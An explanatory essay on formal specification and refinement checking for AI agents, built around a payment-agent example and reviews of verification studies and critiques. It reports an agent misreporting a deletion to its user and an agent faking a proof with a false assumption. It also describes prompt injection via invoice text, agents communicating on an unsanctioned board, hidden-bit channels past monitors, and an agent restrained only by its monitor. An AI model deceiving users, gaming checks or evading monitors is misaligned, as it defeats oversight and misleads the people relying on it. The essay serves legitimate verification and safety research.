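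With the weaker GPT-5-nano, the monitored and mediated systems lost about 15 percentage points of average completion, and the other two lost 30 to 36. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for the smaller loss. But the agents without the monitor also had the protocol in their prompts, so the comparison is better evidence for the benefit of enforcing the protocol than for the benefit of verifying it. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations by GPT-5-mini and 2,350 by GPT-5-nano.

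### The stalls that remained

Under the monitor, 8.8% of runs ended in a stall, which Xia and colleagues attribute to agents taking steps in the wrong order. The monitor does not check the order in which agents take steps or acquire locks, or whether an agent waits for the message its program requires. They suggest extending the monitor with a counter that tracks each agent's position in its PlusCal program.

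This would turn the monitor into the verified protocol, and the agents could no longer acquire B before A. They could still stall, because an agent could stop where its program requires another step, or wait for one message when its program must be ready for either of two. For freedom from deadlock to carry over to the running system, each agent together with its monitor would have to failures-refine its verified program. The monitor can guarantee the trace part of that refinement, but only experiments can estimate whether the language model keeps accepting the events its program must accept, and the answer may change with every new model.

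TLC did not check liveness, so even a verified protocol may run forever. Xia and colleagues left it out because agents' protocols often contain legitimate loops with no fixed limit. For example, a reviewer may reject a draft any number of times, and a check that required every run to end would flag this protocol as faulty. Xia and colleagues also argue that deadlock is the more dangerous failure, because no agent can act.

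The argument is sound but incomplete, because a cap on rejections would be a safety property, which TLC could check and a monitor could enforce. The experiments also count deadlocks and livelocks together, so the published rates do not show how many stalls were of the kind TLC did not check for.

### Commands that return without doing anything

A monitor's guarantee concerns events, and each event has to correspond to something that happened. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a common case in which it doesn't. Command-line agents assume that a command that returns without an error has done what they asked. The researchers call this the return assumption.

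The assumption often fails when a program asks a question before acting, such as whether to delete a file, because no person is there to answer. If the harness, the software that launches commands for the agent, has closed the program's input, the program receives an end-of-file signal instead of a reply and falls back on a default. Otherwise, the program waits.

Yang and colleagues ran 158 such commands under different conditions. With closed input, 18 of 156 (11.5%) reported success without performing the requested action. A command to delete files, for instance, left them in place. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they normally require, including one that created a cryptographic key with an empty passphrase. When the researchers left a terminal open with nobody typing, 123 of 125 commands hung. Seven of the eight widely used harnesses in the study close the input when no terminal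 is attached.

Both kinds of error can defeat a correct monitor. Suppose the payment agent pays by running a command, and the monitor records *pay* whenever the command returns without an error. If the command did nothing, the monitor still records ⟨*request*, *approve*, *pay*, *report*⟩, which is a trace of SPEC, and the user gets a report of a payment that never took place. If instead the command normally asks for a final confirmation but this time goes ahead without it, the monitor misses the skipped approval step because that step was never in its alphabet.

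Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls waiting for input among more than two million shell calls in public records of agents at work. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but the consequences can be serious. In one test, a database script asked for confirmation before deleting data. With its input closed, the script deleted the data and reported success, but the agent told its user that the rows "are still present".

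Their remedy, also named RECEIPT, keeps the input open and uses information from the operating system to detect what a program is waiting for. It then tells the agent, which can answer the question or choose another command. The researchers tested it with five open-weight language models on 15 tasks in which an unanswered question stood in the way, with three runs per task and model:

| Condition | Tasks completed, of 225 runs | False claims of success | Tokens used, in millions |
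|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 4.4 |
| Open terminal | 158 | 28 | 10.4 |
| RECEIPT | 176 | 9 | 7.9 |

The improvement came without any change to the language models, all of which date from 2024. However, the agents used nearly twice as many tokens as with closed input, because an agent has to handle any question it receives.

RECEIPT also contains a small verified protocol. Some harnesses type the agent's commands into a terminal that stays open, so a queued command can arrive as the answer to a question the agent has not yet seen. In the database test, one harness delivered a queued `cd` command this way, and the script took it as an answer and rebuilt the database. RECEIPT holds back such input until the agent has read the question. Yang and colleagues used two model checkers to verify that no order of events can break this rule. This verification does constrain the running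 system, because the rule applies to the harness, which is ordinary code, and not to the language model's choice of commands. Someone still has to establish that the code matches its formal model, and tools such as Specula aim to automate that comparison. Yang and colleagues ran 30 test cases on real processes.

Detection is less certain than the protocol. In a separate test, RECEIPT recognised 85% of the waiting commands and raised no false alarms. It also does not check whether a command that returned normally had the intended effect. The payment agent would be safer if *pay* stood for an entry in the bank's records, which the host can look up, rather than for a command that ended without an error.

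## What does it cost to write the specification, and how often is it wrong?

The one-line payment specification leaves out most of what makes payments difficult. A company would soon want refunds, deadlines and a rule for what to do when the bank doesn't respond. Somebody then has to choose the events, state the orders in which they may occur, describe how the bank and the clock behave, check that the specification matches what the company intended, and revise it when any of this changes.

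### Adding refunds, deadlines and failures

Suppose the user may undo the latest payment, once. This adds *undo* (the user asks for the money back) and *refund* (the agent recovers it) to the alphabet. The specification must now track whether the user can still undo a payment, which increases its states from four to eight.

The next requirements are deadlines. As before, *tick* marks the passing of an hour. At most 24 ticks may pass between *approve* and *pay*, and the user has 720 ticks, or 30 days, to ask for a refund. Every possible count of ticks needs its own state, so there are now 2,192 states.

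Then suppose the bank may reject a payment. Let h be the number of hours since the latest payment, or "none" if the user has nothing left to undo. With the ticks left out, the specification is

IDLE(h) = request → (approve → PAY(h) □ deny → report → IDLE(h)) □ undo → refund → report → IDLE(none)

PAY(h) = pay → report → IDLE(0) ⊓ fail → report → IDLE(h)

where *undo* is available only if h is a number. Before this change, h stopped mattering once the user approved a new payment, because the new payment would replace the old one. Now the new payment may fail and leave the old one open to refund, so the two clocks have to run side by side. The count rises to 19,917.

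Finally, an order may go out without any answer coming back. PAY(h) gains a third option,

lost → (paid → report → IDLE(0) □ unpaid → PAY(h))

so the agent has to learn from the bank what happened before it tries again.

| Rules covered | States, hourly clock | States, daily clock |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before paying | 4 | 4 |
| … and refund the latest payment on request | 8 | 8 |
| … and meet both deadlines | 2,192 | 99 |
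| … and the bank may reject a payment | 19,917 | 160 |
| … and the bank's answer may get lost | 37,667 | 223 |

The daily clock saves many states, but it changes the rule. Allowing one tick between approval and payment permits a delay of almost 48 hours. Allowing none forbids a payment that the user approves just before midnight and the agent makes just after. The hourly clock has the same flaw on a smaller scale, since 24 ticks permit a delay of almost 25 hours.

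A model checker can easily handle 37,667 states; TLC searched 7.7 million for one of TraceFix's protocols. People have the harder job, because each line of the specification settles a question of policy. In this version, a failed payment uses up the approval, so the agent has to ask again. If the bank confirms a payment hours after making it, the 30 days start at the confirmation. Someone who knows the company's payments has to judge whether these choices are right, and that person may never have heard of CSP.

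The states in the table describe only what the company permits. Checking an agent also requires a model of its environment, and an omission from that model can hide a fault. For example, if the bank in the model always answers, an agent that pays again whenever an answer is lost will pass the check. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that Amazon's engineers therefore specify the effects of network errors, disk errors, crashes, data-centre failures and human operators' actions before they check a design.

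The environment can also change while the company's policy stays the same. Any model in which a lost answer ended the call became outdated when the Model Context Protocol began to require clients to resend requests after a broken connection.

### What specifications cost before language models wrote them

The best-documented case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. Its developers proved that the C code refines an abstract specification. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

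| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification, a more detailed design | 0.2 |
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

The abstract specification took four person-months, less than 2% of the total. When the team completed the proof in 2009, it had 4,900 lines of abstract specification, 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof. But the first stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them to fix bugs. Much of the work of getting the specification right therefore appears in the table as proof effort.

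Changing the specification later took more work than writing it had. The team wanted to prove that seL4 keeps data secret, but refinement does not preserve secrecy when a specification leaves choices open, so they removed the choices that programs running on the kernel could observe. Rewriting the specification this way and updating the proofs took 18.5 person-months. The whole proof that programs can't alter data without authority took 7.4 person-months, because refinement does preserve that property.

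For a small optimisation, one day of programming required two or three days of verification. In the original project, interrupts and address spaces took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

Amazon's engineers put in far less effort because they checked designs and did not try to prove anything about code. By 2015 they had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and new users got useful results within two to three weeks. One engineer learned the language and specified how DynamoDB, a database service, replicates data in a couple of weeks. The model checker then found a bug that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed the bug, and the shortest run that showed it had 35 steps. The engineers said they did not know whether the code implemented the verified design.

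The sequel, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), gives a less positive account of how easily engineers learn TLA+. As the language spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with it, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Many teams now use P, a language for describing a system as state machines that send each other messages. Since 2023, a tool called PObserve has also compared logs from running systems with their P specifications. This partly answers the question of whether the code matches the specification, and it means a specification is still useful after the design is finished.

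Philips Healthcare used CSP to develop software for X-ray systems without expecting its engineers to learn the algebra. The engineers described components in tables, and the commercial tool ASD:Suite used an earlier version of FDR to check that each component's design refined its interface. Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues explain that the tool hides CSP from its users, runs a fixed set of checks, draws each error trace as a diagram and generates the finished code. Philips saw a strong reduction in defects. Fixed checks save work because nobody has to write them, but for the same reason they can't cover a rule specific to one company, such as a 30-day refund.

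### Models of existing code

Language models have changed these costs most where a program already exists and somebody needs a model of it. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of coding agents that writes TLA+ models of programs and uses them to find bugs. Some of the researchers had previously spent months writing such models by hand. The system took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 in language-model usage per program.

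Specula's agents first collect invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. They draw these from the code, its comments, bug reports and documentation, and have to cite evidence for each one. They then write a model detailed enough to test the invariants. Next, they add logging to the program, run the program and check that the model can perform every recorded trace. This is trace refinement on a sample of runs, with the program as the implementation and the model as the specification.

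Agents can pass this test by making the model too permissive. While modelling the database Kudu, an agent let a new message overwrite part of a server's log unconditionally. All the recorded traces then fitted the model, but a delayed message in the model could delete committed data. To catch such errors, Specula also checks the model against the invariants. If the model violates one, Specula tries to reproduce the violation in the real program. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% led to corrections of the model or the invariants.

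Across 48 open-source systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68 of them by publication. One was a deadlock in the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs that had gone unnoticed for at least five years. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same language model without Specula's procedure found 2. The procedure needs a strong model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 it found 10 of the 62, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 it found none.

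The right invariant can depend on facts outside the code. Raft, a standard protocol for keeping copies of data consistent, requires committed data to be in durable storage. MongoDB can be set to commit data that its servers hold only in memory, which is faster. Specula found this in the revision history and replaced the textbook invariant with a weaker one. The weaker invariant is correct for finding departures from MongoDB's design, but a customer whose data must survive a power cut needs the stronger one.

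### From stated intent to a specification

For a new agent there may be no code to learn from, only a description of what people want. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, present VeriSpecGen, which turns a description of a small function into a formal condition on its inputs and outputs, written in the proof language Lean. ("Refinement" in the title means repeated correction, not the relation between SPEC and IMPL.)

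In VeriSpecGen, a language model splits the description into single requirements and writes tests for each. Some tests contain correct answers that the specification must accept, and others contain wrong answers or invalid inputs that it must reject. Each test has a link to its requirement, so a failure shows which clause needs repair. For example, a first specification for finding the most frequent element of a list might omit the rule for ties. A test with a tie exposes the omission, and VeriSpecGen then rewrites only the faulty clause. Once all the tests pass, the language model tries to write new ones that the specification fails.

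On the benchmark VERINA, Claude Opus 4.5 produced correct specifications for 59.0% of tasks when it wrote them directly, 72.2% when it revised them by its own judgement without tests, and 86.6% with VeriSpecGen. For a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same self-revision lowered the score from 29.3% to 27.0%, while VeriSpecGen raised it to 50.3%.

The expected answers in VeriSpecGen's tests came from a program that a language model had also written. If the program and the specification are based on the same misreading, the specification will pass the tests.

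*BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for misreadings directly. It writes a specification as numbered clauses in ordinary prose, predicts how a correct program should behave, generates up to 20 candidate programs from the clauses, and runs them on the same inputs. In one puzzle, a player may erase a number from a list only if it isn't divisible by its position plus one, and the program must decide whether the player can erase the whole list. The description doesn't state whether the remaining numbers move up after each deletion. For the list [1, 3], the answer is yes if they do and no if they don't. When candidates disagree on a point like this, BeSpec tries to resolve it using the examples supplied with the task, then the agreement among candidates that pass those examples, and finally a language model. It then adds the missing rule.

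With GPT-5-mini, BeSpec solved an average of 70.6% of programming problems, compared with 64.6% for the best of nine other methods. A language model classified 1,063 remaining failures from three models, attributing only 37 to a weak specification and most of the others to programming errors. A human judge agreed with 80 of 100 sampled classifications.

Both studies could measure success because the benchmarks came with hidden tests, so someone had decided the right answers before the language model started. A company writing rules for its first payment agent has no hidden tests, and to write them it would have to answer most of the questions that the specification is supposed to settle.

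### Proofs

Proof consumed most of the effort on seL4, and a program can check each step of a proof automatically. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 70 theorems about TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of them (44.3%) within three attempts each. Its attempts cost $329 in total, and a successful proof averaged about 500 lines. No model proved the only refinement theorem in the set, which relates a protocol for keeping processors' memory caches consistent to an abstract description of memory. Across all models and settings, 1,455 of the 2,068 failed attempts were unfinished proofs, often because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant.

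An automatic check lets an agent fail hundreds of times without needing anyone's attention. Parsers can check a specification's syntax, recorded traces can reveal behaviour missing from a model, and proof checkers can reject invalid proofs. But no program can check whether 30 days is the right refund period. As the other steps take less work, decisions like this will make up a growing share of the effort.

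### How often specifications are wrong

The published figures measure different things, but in each case checking exposed errors that the writers had missed:

| Specifications | Errors found |
|---|---|
| seL4's two specifications | about 250 changes to fix bugs in the first stage of the proof |
| Specula's, for 48 programs | models repaired for all 48, invariants revised for 36 |
| The 95 collected for TLAPS-Bench | 46 issues found while preparing the benchmark |
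| VeriSpecGen's, for small functions, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.4% still wrong after all corrections |

A specification that is too weak permits something its authors meant to forbid. The choice between *pay* and *fail*, for example, permits an agent that reports a failure every time without contacting the bank. Mutation is a way to find such gaps. A tester breaks a working agent in many small ways and checks whether the specification rejects each broken version. For the original four-state specification, five such faults give these results:

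| Fault put into the agent | Does SPEC reject it? |
|---|---|
| Pays without asking | yes |
| Pays twice after one approval | yes |
| Starts the next request without reporting | yes |
| Pays ten times the approved amount | no |
| Reports a payment after a denial | no |

SPEC's alphabet can't express amounts or the content of reports, so the tester has to put the last two faults into the agent's program rather than a CSP model with the same alphabet. VeriSpecGen's wrong answers work in much the same way. VeriSpecGen tries to invent tests that break a finished specification, which raised the score for Claude Opus 4.5 from 81.0% to 86.6%.

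Other specifications are too strong and forbid acceptable behaviour. When Specula modelled a network operating system, it assumed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. In fact, both can be on standby during a handover, and Specula needed four corrections, each prompted by another legitimate exception. Replaying recorded good runs finds this type of error if the records include the exceptions. When the specification rejects a recorded run, somebody has to decide whether the specification or the system is at fault.

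A rule can also hold vacuously, because the situation it covers never arises. "After a lost answer, check with the bank before paying again" is true of every agent if the bank in the model never loses an answer. To test for this in CSP, one can define a process that allows everything except *lost*,

NEVER = □ {e → NEVER : e ∈ Σ ∖ {lost}}

and check whether the system trace-refines it. Here the check ought to fail. If it passes, *lost* can't happen, and the model has not tested the rule at all. If it fails, the checker prints a run that contains *lost*, which is a useful example in itself.

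Cheng, Tang and colleagues found a gap of this sort in a specification of MongoDB. The specification wrongly let one transaction read through two routers with different timestamps, and earlier model checking had missed the error because its setup had only one router. The team also saw an agent "prove" a theorem by adding an assumption equivalent to FALSE, from which anything follows. Their software now forbids new assumptions. People can still write inconsistent assumptions by accident, and the remedy is to look for an example that satisfies all of them.

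In the reverse case, requirements contradict each other and no agent can comply. The payment specification with lost answers is an example. After *lost*, the agent may not pay, report or give up until the bank answers, but after 24 ticks the specification does not allow another hour to pass. If the bank stays silent for longer, every agent breaks the specification. A checker can find this by running the specification in parallel with a clock that never stops and a bank that may stay silent, and searching for deadlock. It will report one after the 24th tick. A possible repair is to let the agent report that it doesn't know what happened and hand the case to a person.

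### Showing runs to people

These checks still leave the question of what the company wants. Someone who can't read CSP can often answer it when shown a particular run. Suppose a language model proposes two specifications. In one, a failed payment uses up the user's approval, and in the other the agent may try again. A refinement check between them returns the trace

⟨*request*, *approve*, *fail*, *pay*⟩

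which translates into a plain question: if you approve a payment and the bank rejects it, may the agent try again without asking you? BeSpec's list [1, 3] does the same job, except that BeSpec may let a language model answer.

The method finds only the points on which the candidate specifications differ. If both omit the amount, no trace will distinguish them on that point. A person can judge only a few of the infinitely many runs, so it makes sense to choose runs near a boundary, such as one with a refund request in the 720th hour.

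### How far a partial specification goes

A company can start with the rule it cares about most. Requiring a fresh approval for every payment takes two states:

GATE = approve → READY

READY = pay → GATE □ approve → READY

with all other events free to happen at any time. If *pay* stands for each order that the agent sends, this rule prevents the agent from paying again by itself after a lost answer, although the rule has no event for lost answers. The full specification used 37,667 states for this and the other rules. The saving has a price. The user has to approve every retry, and may unknowingly approve a second payment when the first one went through.

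More rules can be added later by running them in parallel with the earlier ones. A new rule never weakens the earlier ones, but it can introduce a deadlock, as with the rules that NOMOS compiled, so the combination needs a new check after each addition.

Industrial practice supports starting with a small specification. Amazon's engineers model the core of a design and reserve proofs for critical security boundaries, such as the language that determines who may access what. Specula builds a separate, simplified model for each scenario it considers risky, and more than 99% of its invariants are safety properties. Model checking exposed 200 of the 249 bugs Specula found. Breadth-first search found 187 of those 200, and the median run leading to a violation in these cases had only nine steps.

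This is good evidence that an incomplete specification that takes little effort to write can find serious bugs, but it doesn't show what share of them it finds, because nobody knows how many remain. The usual rules also don't cover some failures. Amazon's 2025 account describes overloads in which clients' repeated retries keep a service from recovering. No single step is wrong, and Amazon's engineers use simulations to study these overloads.

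A partial specification gives most of the benefit when most of the possible harm can happen only through a few events, as with a payment agent whose only way to move money is *pay*. It helps much less with an agent that writes to customers, because nearly everything that could go wrong is in the wording of its messages, which a short rule about when it may send them would not check.

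## Does conformity to a specification deserve to be called alignment?

Few people who favour formal specifications claim that obeying one is enough for alignment. *Structure and Guarantees*, the essay series that includes *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, uses "alignment" mainly to mean getting the specification right. It compares this to making a wish to a genie, who may grant the literal wording with terrible results. On this view, conformity matters because it lets people argue about a text they can read, criticise and change before the system runs, rather than about what an AI might do.

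### Settling what we want in the specification

A specification states what people want from a program, but not how the program should achieve it. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* argues that a specification can therefore be much simpler than the program and easier to audit, because much of the complexity in real code comes from making it fast. The payment specification fits on one line and does not mention language models, servers or retries. Someone who disagrees with it can point to the event they would change.

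Instructions in English are specifications too, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a system against them. According to one comment in the discussion of *Rewrite all the code all the time*, there is a further risk that an attacker might word a requirements document so that it means the right thing to a specialist but makes a language model misbehave.

A short specification is of little use if the layers below it need long ones that nobody can audit. The payment program depends on a compiler and a processor, and the definition of a programming language can fill a book. Assumptions may also differ between neighbouring layers. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* gives the example of a program that reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The programmer may expect a safe default value, while the compiler treats the read as an error after which it may do anything, including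 removing the program's safety checks. Separate proofs for the two layers could both succeed despite this mismatch. If engineers join the proofs into one, any mismatch that matters makes a step of the combined proof fail.

Stepwise refinement has the same advantage. If every refinement step holds, an auditor has to trust only the specification at the top and the description of the lowest layer, such as the hardware. In one of the essay's examples, a lightbulb controlled over the internet, a single proof covers all the digital parts.

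Proof is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected automation to shift the difficulty to the specification.

### Attacks that nobody listed

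The *Structure and Guarantees* series also argues that a correctness proof excludes attacks that its writers never thought of. An attacker who could inject and run code in a system could make it do anything its programming language can express. If the specification forbids even one of those behaviours, no valid proof of conformity could exist for a system open to such an attack. A proof therefore rules out all such attacks, even if the specification never mentions code injection. For example, the specification of an adding service might require only that its outputs be positive. An attacker who injected code could make the service output zero, which would violate the specification.

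The payment specification forbids ⟨*request*, *pay*⟩. If a malicious message could take over the host, the host could perform this trace. A proof that the host refines SPEC for every message it could receive therefore rules out all such takeovers.

The argument works for attacks that give the attacker full control. But an attacker who only wants to change the payee doesn't have to violate SPEC, because SPEC does not mention payees. Text planted in an invoice could change the payee by misleading the language model, without injecting any code. The series accepts that its reassurance covers learned components only when they are implementation details, but much current AI relies on them to meet the specification in the first place.

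### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of proposals for basing AI safety on verification. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposals have three parts. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its outputs, a safety specification describes what must hold in those surroundings, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. In CSP notation, the simplest version of the check is

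SPEC ⊑ AI ‖ WORLD

GUARD, the process that stops an agent from sending data after it has read both a web page and a private file, checks only what has already happened. A verifier with a world model can also reject an action because of its predicted consequences. The verifier's guarantee may be probabilistic. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, gives the example of guaranteeing that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

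The British research agency ARIA funds a £59 million programme along these lines, described in its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

ARIA changed that plan as AI progressed. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work because David Dalrymple, then its director, expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, explaining that events had refuted the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect against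 openly available models if people choose to run them without it.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and focuses on making society more resilient. The programme's remaining money goes to open-source tools for large-scale verification and to applications, starting with security-critical software. ARIA also called for teams to attack the verified components. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and their assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so the programme also funds work to help people write and audit specifications and agree on acceptable risks.

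The change of plan is evidence about how quickly governments and companies would adopt gatekeepers. It is weaker evidence about whether the method works for a system such as a power grid, because ARIA cancelled the second round before its projects began.

### Cases that nobody can specify

Much of the debate on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong about formal verification concerns whether anyone can write a specification for the cases that matter most. A proof needs a formal definition of safe AI, and people might one day write one, define safe AI only in ordinary language, or never define it at all.

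Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A chatbot's reply may end up in a political speech or a private email, so a modeller cannot tell whose beliefs to describe. The modeller could add an event *mislead* to the alphabet and forbid it, but no program could reliably recognise when it happened.

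Proof doesn't catch a wrong specification either. In the LessWrong thread *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*, one participant worries that developers might accidentally reverse the sign of part of an AI's reward. Another replies that the sign is probably part of the specification, and that a theorem prover is little more help than a whiteboard with specifications.

Defenders answer that a specification can be useful without covering safety as a whole. A comment on Dickson's post points out that a DNA synthesiser could be proved unable to make certain listed pathogens without anyone having to define harm to the human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly proposes specifying which states a system must avoid and leaving out most human preferences.

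It also describes a design that needs no complete definition of safety. A powerful controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier checks only whether the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, and if not, it hands control to the cautious controller. This depends on having a safe state to return to. For example, a payment agent can stop making payments, but it can't recall an email that a customer has already read.

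The same defence concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. Yet the approach is aimed at AI that may be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could specify that an AI must not do this and, if the answer is to use such an AI only for tasks with formally verifiable solutions, what fraction of economically valuable work that leaves. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He thinks developers who used it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

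The objection is convincing for harms that lie in what words mean. It is weaker for harms that can only happen through a few recognisable events, such as payments or commands to a power station. How much of the danger from AI falls into each group is an open question.

### Specifications that go out of date

A specification may be right when people write it and wrong a year later. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a fixed specification of values is not enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned. The argument has three premises:

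- Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale.
- A capable AI changes the world for which people wrote its values.

Spizzirri illustrates the third premise with consent. At first, "get the user's consent" means "get explicit approval". Later, the assistant becomes part of the user's life, and the user trusts it enough to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still obtains approval, and *approve* would still occur in the payment model exactly as before, but approval no longer establishes that the user decided freely.

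Spizzirri objects to specifications only at "closure", when they stop responding to the process they govern. Closed specifications are often adequate for limited, monitored tools such as the payment agent, but they become dangerous for autonomous systems whose own activity makes the specifications obsolete.

The natural reply is to specify how the specification may change. Suppose a company limits each payment to *n* pounds but wants to be able to revise the limit:

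LIMIT(n) = □ {pay.m → LIMIT(n) : m ≤ n} □ propose.k → (ratify → LIMIT(k) □ reject → LIMIT(n))

The agent may propose a new limit *k*, which takes effect only if the company ratifies it. The process LIMIT stays the same when the limit changes, so a trace check can establish that the agent never exceeds the latest ratified limit. The company must also ensure that only its own staff can produce the *ratify* event.

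Spizzirri anticipates versions of this reply and makes two objections. Rules for resolving conflicts between values are also values, so they need justification too, and the chain of justifications either ends arbitrarily or never ends. Regular updates only replace one fixed target with another, a "fresher dead snapshot". LIMIT illustrates the second objection. If the agent starts splitting large payments into small ones, changing *n* won't help much. The company needs a new rule, perhaps about total spending per day, and LIMIT provides no way to add one.

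But the company can stop the agent, rewrite the whole specification, including its alphabet, and check the agent again. Whether this is quick enough depends on how fast the agent changes its surroundings. The regress also seems less damaging in practice than in theory. A club can have a useful rule for amending its constitution even if nobody can justify that rule with a higher one.

Spizzirri's alternative is an "open" specification, in which a system's values, and even the concepts it uses to express them, keep developing through its dealings with people. This would make refinement hard to apply, because if a system may revise what it is permitted to do as it goes along, almost anything it does could count as a revision. Spizzirri acknowledges that checking an open specification would be at least as hard as checking a closed one, and that such a system's values could drift or be manipulated.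 A fixed amendment rule is less flexible, but an auditor can test whether a system's revisions follow it.

### A model is not the world

Dickson's main objection is that safety depends on the physical world, which proofs about systems of symbols don't cover. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain programming faults, but not a defective transistor or a failed parachute. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only roughly 20% of the risk.

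*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model need not be exact. It has to allow for everything that could really happen, and it may allow for more. Refinement makes this precise. Let REAL stand for everything the AI's surroundings can actually do. If

WORLD ⊑ REAL and SPEC ⊑ AI ‖ WORLD

then substituting REAL for WORLD gives

SPEC ⊑ AI ‖ WORLD ⊑ AI ‖ REAL

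and the guarantee carries over to the real surroundings. A model that only requires a temperature to stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature.

The two sides apply this differently to viruses. Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body, and notes that in 2022 researchers could simulate a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. The defence replies that one can show a virus cannot infect anyone by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the virus's proteins could let it into a cell, it is harmless, although the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. This check is far less work than a full simulation, but it covers only infection. Dickson points out that someone could also do harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a DNA sequence directly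 into human cells.

The remaining difficulty is the condition WORLD ⊑ REAL, which nobody can prove because REAL is not a mathematical object. Scientists can only look for evidence against it. A very permissive model of the world is more likely to satisfy the condition but supports fewer conclusions. If we model the bank in the payment example as CHAOS, which may do or refuse anything, we can still prove that the agent never orders an unapproved payment, but we can't prove that any money arrives.

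The defence therefore adds a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious mode when they differ. The switch may come soon enough when a temperature drifts out of range, but it would come too late if the first sign of an error were an epidemic.

### Effects outside the alphabet

A world model can also fail by leaving out a whole type of event. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that a proof closes the gap between specification and implementation, but attackers can still exploit the gap between the specification and the world or use side channels. It therefore treats proof as one layer of defence among several.

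In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. If the alphabet of a CSP model doesn't include such messages, the model neither permits nor forbids them, and a refinement proof doesn't cover them. One remedy is to choose events through which every effect has to pass. A model of an agent on a computer might record each network packet and each write to a shared disk, instead of only the official tool calls. This makes the model larger, and it still leaves out physical effects such as heat.

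Permitted events can carry hidden messages too, as when an agent reveals a secret bit by its choice of tray. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to require a proof that each answer is the only correct one. If a task has N acceptable answers and the AI may also decline to answer, it can convey up to

log₂(N + 1)

bits through its choice. With a unique answer, this is one bit. The limit applies to each task, however, so 20 tasks could still reveal a six-digit passcode. Many useful tasks, such as writing a letter, have no unique answer. For these, the defence suggests limiting how much information the choice of answer can contain.

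### The same behaviour for different reasons

An agent may keep a rule because it accepts the rule, or because something prevents it from doing otherwise. This agent is always ready to pay without waiting for approval:

TEMPTED = request → (pay → report → TEMPTED □ approve → pay → report → TEMPTED □ deny → report → TEMPTED)

If SPEC runs as a monitor and shares every event with it, the unapproved payment can't happen, and in all three of CSP's models

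TEMPTED ‖ SPEC = SPEC

An obedient agent with the same monitor also gives SPEC, so checking the whole system can't distinguish that agent from TEMPTED. Checking the agent alone can, because only TEMPTED has the trace ⟨*request*, *pay*⟩. Refinement covers everything a process could do, including what it never gets the opportunity to do. But nobody has a complete description of what a language model could do, and a description based on tests will leave out whatever the tests did not provoke.

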